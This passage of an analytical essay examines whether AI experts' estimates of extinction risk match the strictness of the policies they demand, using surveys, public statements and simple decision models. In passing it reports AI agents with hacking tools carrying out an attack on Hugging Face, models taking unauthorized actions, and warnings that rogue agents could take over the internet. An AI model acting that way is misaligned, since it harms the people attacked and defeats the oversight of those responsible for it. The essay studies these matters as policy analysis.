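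Five state legislators, who sponsored the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, had made a more definite request on 3 September, five days before he resigned. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately, "jointly negotiated and independently verifiable by third parties". The legislators wanted this in addition to government action, which they thought would probably be too slow. The employees had asked the government for help with pacing in July, but the legislators wanted the companies to start without waiting for it.

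### Why don't they just stop?

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent that has hacking tools and few safety checks and can run for days without supervision. He writes that companies could stop developing such agents today with "essentially zero impact" on their projected revenue. He suspects that they continue because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence. He doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent, but thinks they can still do a great deal of harm.

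Newport's proposal might well have prevented the Hugging Face attack. It would do less about Hubinger's fear, which concerns superintelligence rather than this summer's agents. The claim about revenue is also doubtful. Customers want agents that can work for a long time without help, and an agent that can do this on an ordinary programming job may need only different tools and instructions to carry out a break-in. If companies stopped testing for hacking ability, their agents would still have it, and the companies would know less about it. But they could isolate the tests much better.

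Newport also wrongly writes that the Anthropic employees "declared that they have no interest in stopping". Hubinger had signed the July statement, and Anthropic had said it expected to pause if its rivals did. It would be fairer to complain that both positions let work continue until somebody else acts.

### The chief executives join in

On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), he warned that rogue AI agents could take over the entire internet in as little as six months. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI company, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In an interview with ABC News (2026), Coxon called the essay "a substantial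 step" towards what he wanted.

The chief executives had moved from wanting the option to slow down to saying they should, but they hadn't agreed on how much. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His argument is partly right, because once two companies publicly agree with each other, neither can still claim that the other would refuse. But a failure to slow down wouldn't prove bad faith, because Google, Meta and Musk's company would also have to join, and some of the July signatories worried that competition law might forbid such a deal.

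### Is it marketing?

Other critics share Sacks's suspicion, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, raise their valuations and invite rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Axios answered that its reporters had talked to dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly frightened, but it conceded that outsiders could not check the warnings.

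The timing of Anthropic's June article looks suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed confidentially for a stock listing only days earlier, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. By September the reported figure was approaching $2 trillion, so the warnings evidently hadn't frightened investors away. Some of the warnings also have a less cynical explanation, since US law requires a company to disclose serious risks to investors before it goes public.

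The fear didn't come from marketing. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before either company existed. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 gave the same typical answers, 5% and 10%, as those surveyed in 2023. Bengio and Russell, who work at universities, give the same warning. A company might still exaggerate a real fear, so we should check what people gave up by speaking out in 2026.

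| Act | What it cost | What weakens it as evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signing the July statement | Very little | Their employers supported it, and it slowed nothing down |
| Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan | Embarrassed his employer shortly before its listing | He kept his job |
| Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 | Delayed a very large sale of shares | The plan had reportedly already slipped towards 2027 |
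| Coxon's resignation | A well-paid job and his Anthropic shares | He had been there for four months and still owns OpenAI shares |

The strongest evidence of sincerity is that Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have become his. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", and Forlini gives him credit for this. He could still gain from OpenAI's valuation, but he had just accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which was unlikely to raise it. Hubinger's statement is nearly as hard to explain as advertising, because a company might boast that its product is dangerously powerful, but not that nobody there knows how to make it safe.

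The 267 anonymous signatures are also some evidence that the fear is sincere, because those signers got no publicity. Coxon said executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If the fear were a sales pitch, they should sound calmer in private.

### What shares do to a demand

An employee can sincerely fear AI and still have a conflict of interest. At a valuation of $2 trillion, an Anthropic employee who owns 0.001% of the company has shares worth $20 million. If a slowdown reduced their value by a quarter, she would lose $5 million. If it also cut her own risk of dying by one percentage point, that cut would be worth $100,000 to her at the $10 million that US agencies use for a statistical life. Rich people will pay more for safety, but even at ten times that value the benefit would be $1 million, so she would oppose the slowdown if she thought only of herself.

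For employees like her, then, money is mostly a reason to keep quiet, or to talk about the danger without doing anything that would reduce profits. The July statement fits the second description well. So does an offer to pause only if everyone else does, since such a pause would leave each company's position in the race unchanged. But a selfless person might make the same offer for fear of handing the lead to someone worse, so we can't infer the motive from the request alone.

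Self-interest therefore doesn't explain the warnings well, though it could partly explain why the demands are mild. It can't be the only reason, because Clyde, Carroll and Surraco were all working for companies about to go public when they asked for something stricter than the statement they signed.

### Staying

Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, but Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed. The effect of leaving depends on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable. His departure let him speak freely to an enormous audience, but it didn't slow Anthropic down if the company replaced him with someone equally good. Hubinger works on alignment. If he left, Anthropic would probably build the same models with less help from people who take the risk of extinction seriously.

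Another reason for safety researchers to stay is that they have more access than outsiders. The two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack could examine only 18 days of activity, while OpenAI's staff could presumably look at everything. But safety work also helps a company sell its products, because customers prefer models that follow instructions. A researcher who makes a model more obedient may speed up the development of the next, more dangerous one.

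The argument from influence depends on whether employees use their influence. A commenter on Mowshowitz's article said such letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated in 2023. Nearly all of them had threatened to leave. The July signatories made no threat and addressed their request to Washington. Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their leverage over time, and Favaro and Clark's figures suggest a reason, which is that a company has less to fear from a walkout when its AI does most of its research.

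The weakest argument for staying in Coxon's old job is that someone less careful might take over. It only holds if a careful person does the job more safely. That may be true of someone who decides when to release a model, but it is hard to see how an engineer's worry makes a pretraining run safer.

### Should a company shut down?

Anthropic likewise argues that if it closed, less careful companies would lead. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a more safety-minded company, and it recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", according to Huamani (2026).

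In Häggström's story about a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge, the driver couldn't use another driver's willingness to try as an excuse, because the passengers could stay out of both cars. Anthropic's defence works only if somebody will make everyone take the jump anyway. In that case the world is better off with the best driver, provided that Anthropic is the best and that its presence doesn't make the others drive faster.

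A made-up example shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose the extinction risk is 10% with Anthropic in the race, and its less careful rivals would raise it by a fifth, to 12%, if Anthropic shut down. With one fewer competitor to fear, those rivals might take more time over safety. Anthropic should close if the extra time would cut the 12% risk by a quarter, to 9%, but stay open if it would cut it by only a tenth, to 10.8%. Nobody has measured either effect. Coxon told Axios that Anthropic sometimes shows "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helps it justify pushing ahead. If he is right, its staff probably exaggerate how much harm their rivals would do if Anthropic closed.

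These numbers leave out the signal a shutdown would send. If a company worth close to $2 trillion closed because its leaders thought its product might kill everyone, governments would find the warning much harder to dismiss as marketing. But a company can do this only once, and afterwards it would have no frontier models to study and no part in the negotiations.

Coxon puts the burden of proof on the companies. He wrote that trying to solve alignment in a hurry "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available", and that a private company shouldn't make that decision for everyone. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic isn't clearly on track to solve alignment falls far short of extraordinary confidence.

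A company could also stop only its most dangerous work and keep selling the models it already has. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in the summer of 2026 while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, so a company can pause some training on its own, at least briefly. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

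## Do higher estimates go with stricter demands?

The ranking test is whether people who give higher estimates ask for stricter rules. The table lists eight people's estimates alongside what they ask for now and what they would ideally like the world to do.

| Person | Estimate | Near-term demand | Preferred policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% for extinction; in 2026, 10% within perhaps ten years | Approval before release (2026) | Prohibition of superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it |
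| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% for extinction within ten years (2026) | Tools for a possible later slowdown (2026) | Not known |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% for a catastrophe (2023) | Transparency rule, SB 53 (2025) | Prohibition, on the same terms as Hinton |
| Dario Amodei | 25% for things going "really, really badly" (2025) | Government power to block dangerous models (2026) | Pacing, as far as the democracies' lead over China allows |
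| Paul Christiano | 20% for the death of most humans (2023); "meaningful risk" of losing control (2026) | Not known | Not known |
| Jan Leike | 10–90% for an undefined "doom" (2023) | Tools for a possible later slowdown (2026) | Not known |
| Stuart Russell | None of his own | Transparency rule, SB 53 (2025) | Licensing that demands near-proof of safety, in effect a prohibition for now |
| Yann LeCun | Far less likely than nuclear war | None known; opposed SB 1047 (2024) | Not known |

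LeCun gives the lowest estimate and makes the weakest demands, as the ranking test predicts. Among the others, higher estimates don't consistently go with stricter demands. Only Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates match in event, period and date, and their numbers are nearly the same. Yet Hinton wants frontier models to require approval and has called for a ban on superintelligence, while Hubinger is known only to have asked for the means to slow down later. Russell demands more than almost anyone but gives no number.

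Where people work predicts their demands better than their risk estimates do. The three who have called for a prohibition all work outside the AI companies, and none of the three Anthropic employees is known to have done so. Three people picked at random from these six would be exactly the three outsiders one time in 20. But a search for patterns in a table this small will probably find one. The members of each trio also sign the same documents, so the six people amount to little more than two independent observations.

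A bigger problem is that the table includes only famous people, and how they became famous could create a false link between estimates and demands. For example, 100 researchers might split evenly between high and low estimates, with half of each group wanting strict rules, so that estimates and demands are unrelated. If journalists quoted everyone with a high estimate or strict demands, they would leave out only the 25 with neither. Everyone quoted with a low estimate would then want strict rules, but only half of those with high estimates would, so higher estimates would seem to go with milder demands. If journalists instead wanted a fight between alarmists and sceptics, they would quote only the 25 with high estimates and strict demands and the 25 with low estimates and mild demands, and estimates would seem to match demands perfectly.

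One researcher in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) combines a high estimate with a strict demand. They think extinction could be more likely than not and want an international ban on more powerful AI, because they believe other measures wouldn't bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Neither this case nor Hubinger's shows what is typical.

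### Hinton, 2023 to 2026

Following one person over time at least rules out differences between people as an explanation. Hinton didn't sign the pause letter of March 2023. He left Google later that year so he could speak freely. He and Bengio then signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* quotes the statement in full, and it proposed no rule.

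In 2024 Hinton asked governments to be ready to license future AI systems and backed SB 1047. After raising his estimate of extinction risk that December, he endorsed two weaker bills, SB 813 and SB 53. Judged by his endorsements alone, his demands softened.

But in April 2025, the month of the SB 813 letter, Hinton also asked companies to spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. TechSpot contrasts this with the tiny fraction they were spending. The request doesn't fit any of the five steps of strictness, because it wouldn't stop any model and he proposed no way to enforce it. It would still demand far more of a company than SB 53 does. If safety now gets 1% of the computing, raising its share to a third would cut the computing left for other work by about a third. A company that doubles its computing every year would make up that loss in about seven months, a fairly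 short delay for giving safety research 33 times as much computing.

In October 2025 Hinton signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes his 10% to 20% estimate as the chance that AI wipes out humans after superintelligence is developed. If Hinton means the estimate to be conditional on that development, a prohibition suits it unusually well, because the danger wouldn't arise while the ban held. He also told Rogelberg that AI needs something like a "maternal instinct" towards people, since a baby is his only example of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one. That is a research goal that no legislature could enact today.

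At a 2026 conference in Geneva, Hinton called for strict regulation and said that perhaps 1% of work on AI goes into making it safe, which he called "crazy". According to Black Belt News Network (2026), he complained that opponents of regulation treat it as a brake, and said they want "a very fast car with no steering wheel". Hinton has asked for licensing, which fits his comparison to steering, but also for a ban on superintelligence, which would be a brake.

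His demands have become much stricter since the summer of 2025, while his headline figure has hardly moved. But he now applies that figure to a shorter period, so the yearly risk it implies has roughly tripled, which fits the ranking test. By 2026, however, he could also support stricter proposals and point to the Hugging Face attack, and we can't tell from his record which of these led to his stricter demands.

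### Did Bengio soften?

In January 2026 Bengio told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, traces the change to work at LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025. Its proposed Scientist AI is a model that estimates how likely a statement is to be true and has no goals of its own. In training, most text is labeled as something a person said, and a small part, such as checked proofs, is labeled as fact. Users can then ask the model what is true instead of what a person would say. Bengio wants to use it first as a filter that blocks harmful actions by ordinary AI agents.

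Bengio's demands mostly hadn't become milder by the time of a later interview with 80,000 Hours, although they should have if they followed his estimate. He asked for a treaty among a coalition of governments, with verification strong enough to work without trust, and suggested legal liability as one way to make companies invest in safety. He also asked companies not to let an untrusted AI system design the next generation of AI. Anthropic's model already writes most of the company's code, so following that request strictly could stop much of the current work. As people approach superintelligence, Bengio wants 99.999% confidence that a system isn't deceiving them. That leaves a 0.001% chance of deception, a thousandth of the 1% risk he calls unacceptable, though the standard covers only deception.

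These requests are less sweeping than the prohibition he endorsed in October 2025. But most of them are steps to take now, while the prohibition is a policy he prefers, so the difference is weak evidence that he has retreated. He also declined to update his 2023 estimate of 20%, saying that nobody has the data to calculate such a number, so it is unclear whether, or how far, his estimate has fallen.

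Bengio has a good reason to keep his demands strict even if he is more hopeful. He now thinks a safe method exists, but he doesn't expect competing companies to adopt it on their own. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the risk is 20% unless companies use a safe method, and zero if they do. Suppose also that Bengio once thought such a method had a 20% chance of working and now thinks it has an 80% chance. If companies would adopt a working method only one time in ten without a rule, but always with one, the rule would cut the risk by about 4 percentage points under his old view and about 14 under his new one.

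| Chance that a safe method works | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule | Risk removed by the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 19.6% | 16% | 3.6 points |
| 80% | 18.4% | 4% | 14.4 points |

Without a rule, the good news hardly lowers the risk, but it makes the rule four times as useful. Bengio similarly says that governments will find it easier to require proof of safety once somebody has shown that a safe system can compete.

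Bengio also now considers an AI dictatorship the second-biggest danger, after loss of control, so he wants several governments in charge instead of one. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that ten or twenty governments could also combine to oppress everyone else. Bengio thinks clear rules and a democratic founding group would reduce that danger, but he offers no guarantee.

There is some reason to discount his optimism. He told Wiblin that before 2023 he had neglected the risk because he wanted to feel good about his work. The same wish could now make Scientist AI look more promising to him than it is. He also admitted that he hadn't yet published the mathematics behind it.

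### Surveys of experts

A survey could test the ranking far better than the record of eight famous people if it asked each expert for an extinction probability and the rules they support, then reported how strongly the two answers correlate. No expert survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this.

Severin Field came closest to answering this question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He asked 111 AI experts when humanity should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. They could answer "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible" or as fast as possible. Their answers correlated strongly with how seriously they took the risk. Those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those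 who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

Field didn't ask respondents how likely they thought extinction was or ask about any law, and a person can want AGI to come late without wanting a government to delay it. Only about a tenth of the people he emailed replied. His results also show that people can be concerned about a risk without giving it a high estimate. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

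In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, at least 38% gave a 10% chance or more to an outcome as bad as extinction. When asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster. Even if everyone who chose slower progress was in the worried group, some worried researchers must have preferred the current speed or a faster one.

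*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, a February 2026 poll of 59 existential risk leaders, also asked about spending priorities. The leaders most often wanted more money for advocacy, policy and similar work, and only 15% chose technical safety research as a top priority. On average, they leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing AI takeover and clearly towards spending more on preventing people from seizing power with AI. The survey does not report how these choices correlate with each person's estimate. One commenter objected that the organizers had invited people who largely shared one outlook.

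At a Harvard book event in March 2026, 89 people answered questions about both risk and priorities. Before the talk, their median estimate of the risk was about 50%, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and 93% agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority. Because nearly everyone agreed, people with higher estimates could not be much more likely to agree than the rest. After the talk, the average estimate rose by six percentage points and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, but the published results don't show whether the people who raised their estimates were the same ones who agreed more strongly.

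The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) compares national security experts' estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe with the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Most of the experts, who include former under secretaries and retired senior officers, put the risk at or above that level. This is in effect the tolerable-risk test, and by their own standard the present course fails or barely passes. The result doesn't show whether they would favor audits or a ban.

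Some scientists doubt that the probabilities mean much. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions assumed a "doomer" point of view, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) avoided probabilities and asked researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. It collected 4,260 usable responses in the summer of 2024. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% who named malicious use, and 87% thought AI's benefits at least balance its risks. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something likelier, so for many researchers an extinction estimate may have little to do with why they want regulation.

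### Surveys of the public

Surveys of ordinary people do find that those who see more danger in AI tend to want stricter policies, and the link is fairly strong. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed 2023 survey answers from 1,099 US adults. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements about danger, including that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The combined score correlated at 0.60 with support for slowing AI down and at 0.64 with support for bans on advanced AI. Both links remained after allowing for trust, age, politics and other differences. At the same level of perceived risk, people who trusted the government to regulate AI wanted stricter rules, and people who trusted AI itself wanted milder ones.

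A correlation of 0.6 is high for a survey, but it leaves nearly two-thirds of the variation in demands unexplained. A random sample of eight people would usually be too small to detect a correlation of that size. The average respondent also leaned towards banning AI smarter than humans (4.7 out of 7), even though they slightly disagreed that AI is likely to cause extinction (3.9).

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first, and the preference was stronger among people who saw AI as riskier. The preference was weaker among well-paid, highly educated managers and professionals, who resemble AI scientists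 more than the average citizen does, so the public's pattern may not hold for experts.

How strict the public seems depends on which options pollsters offer. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 1,007 likely voters compared approaches, and most preferred safety measures to either an outright ban or no regulation. But when another pollster asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar plan for a pause and a permanent ban, 68% supported it, Common Dreams reported. In the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe. The same voter could honestly give the moderate answer in the first poll and the strict one in the others. Likewise, how strict a scientist seems can depend on which bill a legislator asks them to endorse.

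### Why equal estimates can lead to different demands

Even a perfect survey wouldn't find a perfect match between risk estimates and policy demands, because reasonable people consider more than the risk. People who agree on the risk can still disagree about the benefits of AI. Wiblin told Bengio he would probably accept a little more risk than Bengio would, perhaps 1%, because AI could reduce other dangers. In Jones's model, someone who expects AI to halve death rates can accept several times as much risk as someone who expects it only to increase wealth.

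They can also disagree about how much a rule would help. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) breaks p(doom) into four component probabilities, and two people can reach the same total from different components. Suppose Clara and David both put the extinction risk at 10%. Clara attributes nine of those ten percentage points to models already on the market, while David attributes nine to models that escape before release. If licensing releases removed three-quarters of the risk from models on the market, Clara's estimate would fall to 3.25% and David's to 9.25%. Clara may settle for the licence, but David has good reason to demand limits on training.

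Rivals can divide them too. Say a pause by the United States would cut the risk from 10% to 4% if China joined, but raise it to 13% if China raced ahead. If *q* is the chance that China joins, the pause lowers the risk when

4% × *q* + 13% × (1 − *q*) < 10%,

that is, when *q* is above one third. Someone who puts *q* at 50% should support the pause, which would bring the risk down to 8.5%. Someone who puts it at 20% should oppose it, because the risk would rise to 11.2%.

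The chance that China joins may depend on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, because there is more room for cooperation when uncontrolled AI looks more harmful. A scientist who expects both governments to come to share her alarm therefore has a reason to ask for a pause that a colleague with the same 10% estimate, but without that expectation, would think reckless.

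## Does political feasibility explain modest demands?

A scientist who thinks a ban on superintelligence would be best may still campaign for a disclosure law, because legislators might pass the law but almost certainly won't pass the ban. Paul Christiano defended this kind of choice in 2023, as did Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, in 2025. Their critics reply that officials who hear only the modest request will conclude that the danger can't be very serious.

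### Two defences of asking for less

Christiano (2023) wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that, in an ideal world, the safest course would be to pause immediately until people were better prepared. He thought a global, lasting and well-enforced pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk significantly. But it would have major drawbacks, and it seemed "unlikely to be implemented without much clearer evidence of serious risk". He therefore promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company says what protections each dangerous ability in a model would require, and promises to stop if it lacks those protections. He also wanted regulation, because some companies would never make such promises.

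Christiano thought that very good policies of this kind could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. He conceded that people could still reasonably object to private companies causing a 1% risk of extinction. One commenter called the tenfold figure "wild" and expected even a strong international treaty to lower the risk only from about 60% to about 50%. Christiano replied that he was assuming international coordination to regulate AI.

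That assumption weakens the argument from feasibility. The weaker policy achieves its tenfold cut only with an international agreement, and the pause looked infeasible in large part because such an agreement is hard to get. Christiano's answer is that governments are much more likely to agree to a halt once they have good safety standards and strong evidence of danger than they are now.

Christiano also predicted that company policies would make regulation easier, and said he would have significant reservations if he thought the opposite. The record since then is mixed. SB 53, which requires companies to follow their published safety plans, is roughly a scaling policy with legal force. But in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a unilateral commitment from its policy, which Christiano had praised.

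In a forum discussion about whether safety researchers at AI companies should publicly call for a stop, Nanda granted that a ban might be nice in theory but didn't think it was "remotely politically tractable". He also expected governments to implement one badly. If he campaigned for any policy, he would choose one that was more likely to happen. Besides doubting a ban's feasibility, he doesn't think alignment is so hard that every plan based on present methods is doomed, so he has less reason than MIRI to want one.

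Political feasibility more clearly explains the position of an Anthropic researcher in the same discussion. They were about 70% confident that a global moratorium lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement, but in 2025 they weren't campaigning for one and wanted to prepare for a later push, after some warning shots or a change in public opinion. Another participant had signed the 2023 pause letter and now found it a bit premature, because early calls for a pause might use up political support that a later one would need.

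### What is an endorsement worth?

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a disclosure law would cut the extinction risk by half a percentage point and has a 60% chance of passing, while a ban would cut it by eight points. The law's expected benefit is

60% × 0.5 = 0.3 points.

The ban does better if its chance of passing is above 0.3 / 8, or 3.75%, so political infeasibility justifies ignoring it only if its chance is lower than that.

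Scientists can't choose which policy passes, but their support can change its chances. Suppose a law would cut extinction risk by 0.5 percentage points and a ban would cut it by 8. If a scientist's endorsement would raise the law's chances of passing from 60% to 65%, or the ban's from 1% to 1.5%, then endorsing the law would reduce expected risk by 0.025 points and endorsing the ban would reduce it by 0.04 points. In this case the scientist should back the ban, even though it will almost certainly fail.

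The answer reverses if calling for a ban makes legislators take the scientist less seriously. If the call lowered the law's chances from 60% to 50%, the loss would be 0.05 points, more than the 0.04 gained. So the argument for modest demands depends less on whether a ban can pass than on whether asking for one makes a smaller measure less likely to pass.

A failed demand can also help later ones. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor, said in a California State Senate press release that the bill had "inspired a national movement for action on AI safety". His group had an interest in the bill being seen as influential, but lawmakers in California and New York did pass AI safety bills the next year.

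### Is it dishonest to ask for second best?

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), by Connor Leahy and Gabe, gives the harshest answer to the feasibility argument. Leahy has long argued in public against building ever larger AI systems. He and Gabe say they have met too many people who think a halt would be great but can't happen, and who therefore advocate something feasible and are tactical about the rest. They call this lying because, by their definition, people lie if they hide a belief in a way that predictably misleads others, whatever their motives.

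They also argue that the silence is self-defeating, because a halt will keep looking unpopular if everyone who privately wants one waits for it to become popular. Other safety researchers had loudly praised scaling policies but kept quiet about wanting a halt, so outsiders kept telling Leahy and Gabe that they held a minority view.

They singled out Christiano as "the loudest silence". A commenter pointed out that Christiano had published his views on a pause on the same forum that day.

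Another commenter objected to the word "lying" and compared the choice to a wage campaign. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide that they would prefer $20. This seems right. Hinton, Bengio and Russell meet this standard on policy, since all three have also publicly called for a prohibition. Their 2024 letter on SB 1047 is more doubtful, because they never mentioned extinction in it.

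Officials can also fail to learn the full extent of a witness's concern because they ask the wrong question. A commenter under Leahy and Gabe's post recalls a May 2023 Senate hearing where Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Sam Altman's earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then turned to jobs, and Altman answered on that subject. Gary Marcus, another witness, remarked that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then said his worst fear was that "we cause significant harm to the world", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to human extinction.

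A commenter on Christiano's post compared the demand for candour to forcing every climate scientist to say that ending capitalism would solve climate change, which he thought wouldn't help even if it were true. The reply was that a scientist can say in the same statement which policy would work best and which one they think can pass. Christiano's post does this. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was promoting scaling policies when people asked him whether he favoured a pause. He responded with *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023), where he disclosed at the top that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

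A scientist can make modest demands and still state the size of the risk and the policy they would prefer. Political feasibility can explain why Hinton endorsed SB 53, but it explains the absence of the word "extinction" from the 2024 letter only if mentioning extinction would have lost votes.

### How officials read a modest bill

Nate Soares thinks advocates lose more by leaving out extinction than by mentioning it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares 2025), he says he advised the people drafting SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for strong, enforceable rules. He argues that anyone who expected everybody to die would be unlikely to ask for annual safety reports, and that officials notice when something is "fishy". He quotes two politicians who were talking about AI as an ordinary industry. Senator Ted Cruz said regulation would put America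 behind China, and J.D. Vance said it would entrench the existing technology companies.

A friend of Soares who had helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson from the veto, concluding that the bill was slightly too controversial and might have passed if it had been a little weaker. Soares admits that each of them took the same events as support for what they already thought.

Some details count against Soares. SB 1047 would also have required safeguards and a means of shutdown, so "annual reports" understates its requirements. Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on the bill, which passed easily, by 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Only the governor's veto stopped it, which also shows how hard it is to judge feasibility in advance.

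Nothing in the veto message suggests that the governor thought the danger was a pretence. Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, and that it wasn't based on enough evidence about what AI can do. Like the professors' letter, his message mentions catastrophe but never extinction.

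Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models and is open to the same complaint about smaller ones. Its duties were less strict, and he now had recommendations from an expert working group. He had written in the veto message that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", yet the law he signed caps fines at $1 million per violation. The passage of a weaker bill is better evidence for the drafter than anything available when Soares wrote. It doesn't show that a bluntly worded bill would have failed, since nobody tried one.

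Soares also has some evidence that bluntness works. At a dinner with an elected official, the other guests went no further than saying that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a far greater worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. When Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky sought endorsements for their book on extinction, they approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. The friend who had worked on SB 1047 said the endorsements slightly contradicted their view of which ideas were acceptable in politics.

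This evidence is one-sided, as Soares partly acknowledges. Most of the elected officials he approached declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private would endorse it in public. Such officials might be easily convinced that the risk is real but still be reluctant to vote on it. The friend also cautioned that bluntness might not have worked in 2023, when the drafting began, even if it worked in 2025.

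### How many people would have to speak up?

Soares and Nanda argued about this in the 2025 forum discussion. Soares thought it would make a big difference if employees of AI companies told officials to shut down every AI company, including their own. He said several elected officials had noticed that none of them did. Nanda doubted that a few more voices would matter when Hinton was already saying such things and the company chiefs weren't. He would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 of the thousands of employees said it. Soares replied that a dozen respected people in one company would be enough to change what their colleagues felt able to say.

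Nanda gave another reason for caution, which is that companies let employees talk to journalists only if they trust them not to cause embarrassment. A researcher who calls the whole industry reckless will probably lose that permission. He thinks listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind. This is a useful warning about employees' demands in general, since a mild public request is weak evidence of what they believe. But it helps only listeners who know to make that assumption, and Nanda concedes that people who watched his own interview may have drawn wrong conclusions from it.

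Nanda's estimate has held up so far. He signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, along with far more than 50 other employees, but the statement didn't call for anyone to stop. Only a few of the signatories' comments came close to what Soares wanted. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "an insane and suicidal thing" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

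Altman said OpenAI had also helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Employees who wanted their employers' support had to ask for something their employers could accept.

### Two companies in a race

Competition is the most common reason companies give for not slowing down. An example shows when it is a good reason. Suppose two companies each value survival at 100 if they finish level with or ahead of their rival, at 80 if they finish behind, and at 0 if everyone dies. The extinction risk is 20% if both race, 18% if only one does, and 5% if neither does. If one company races while its rival slows, its expected value is 82% × 100 = 82, and its rival's is 82% × 80 = 65.6. The table shows a company's expected value from each choice.

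| | Rival slows | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company slows | 95 | 65.6 |
| Company races | 82 | 80 |

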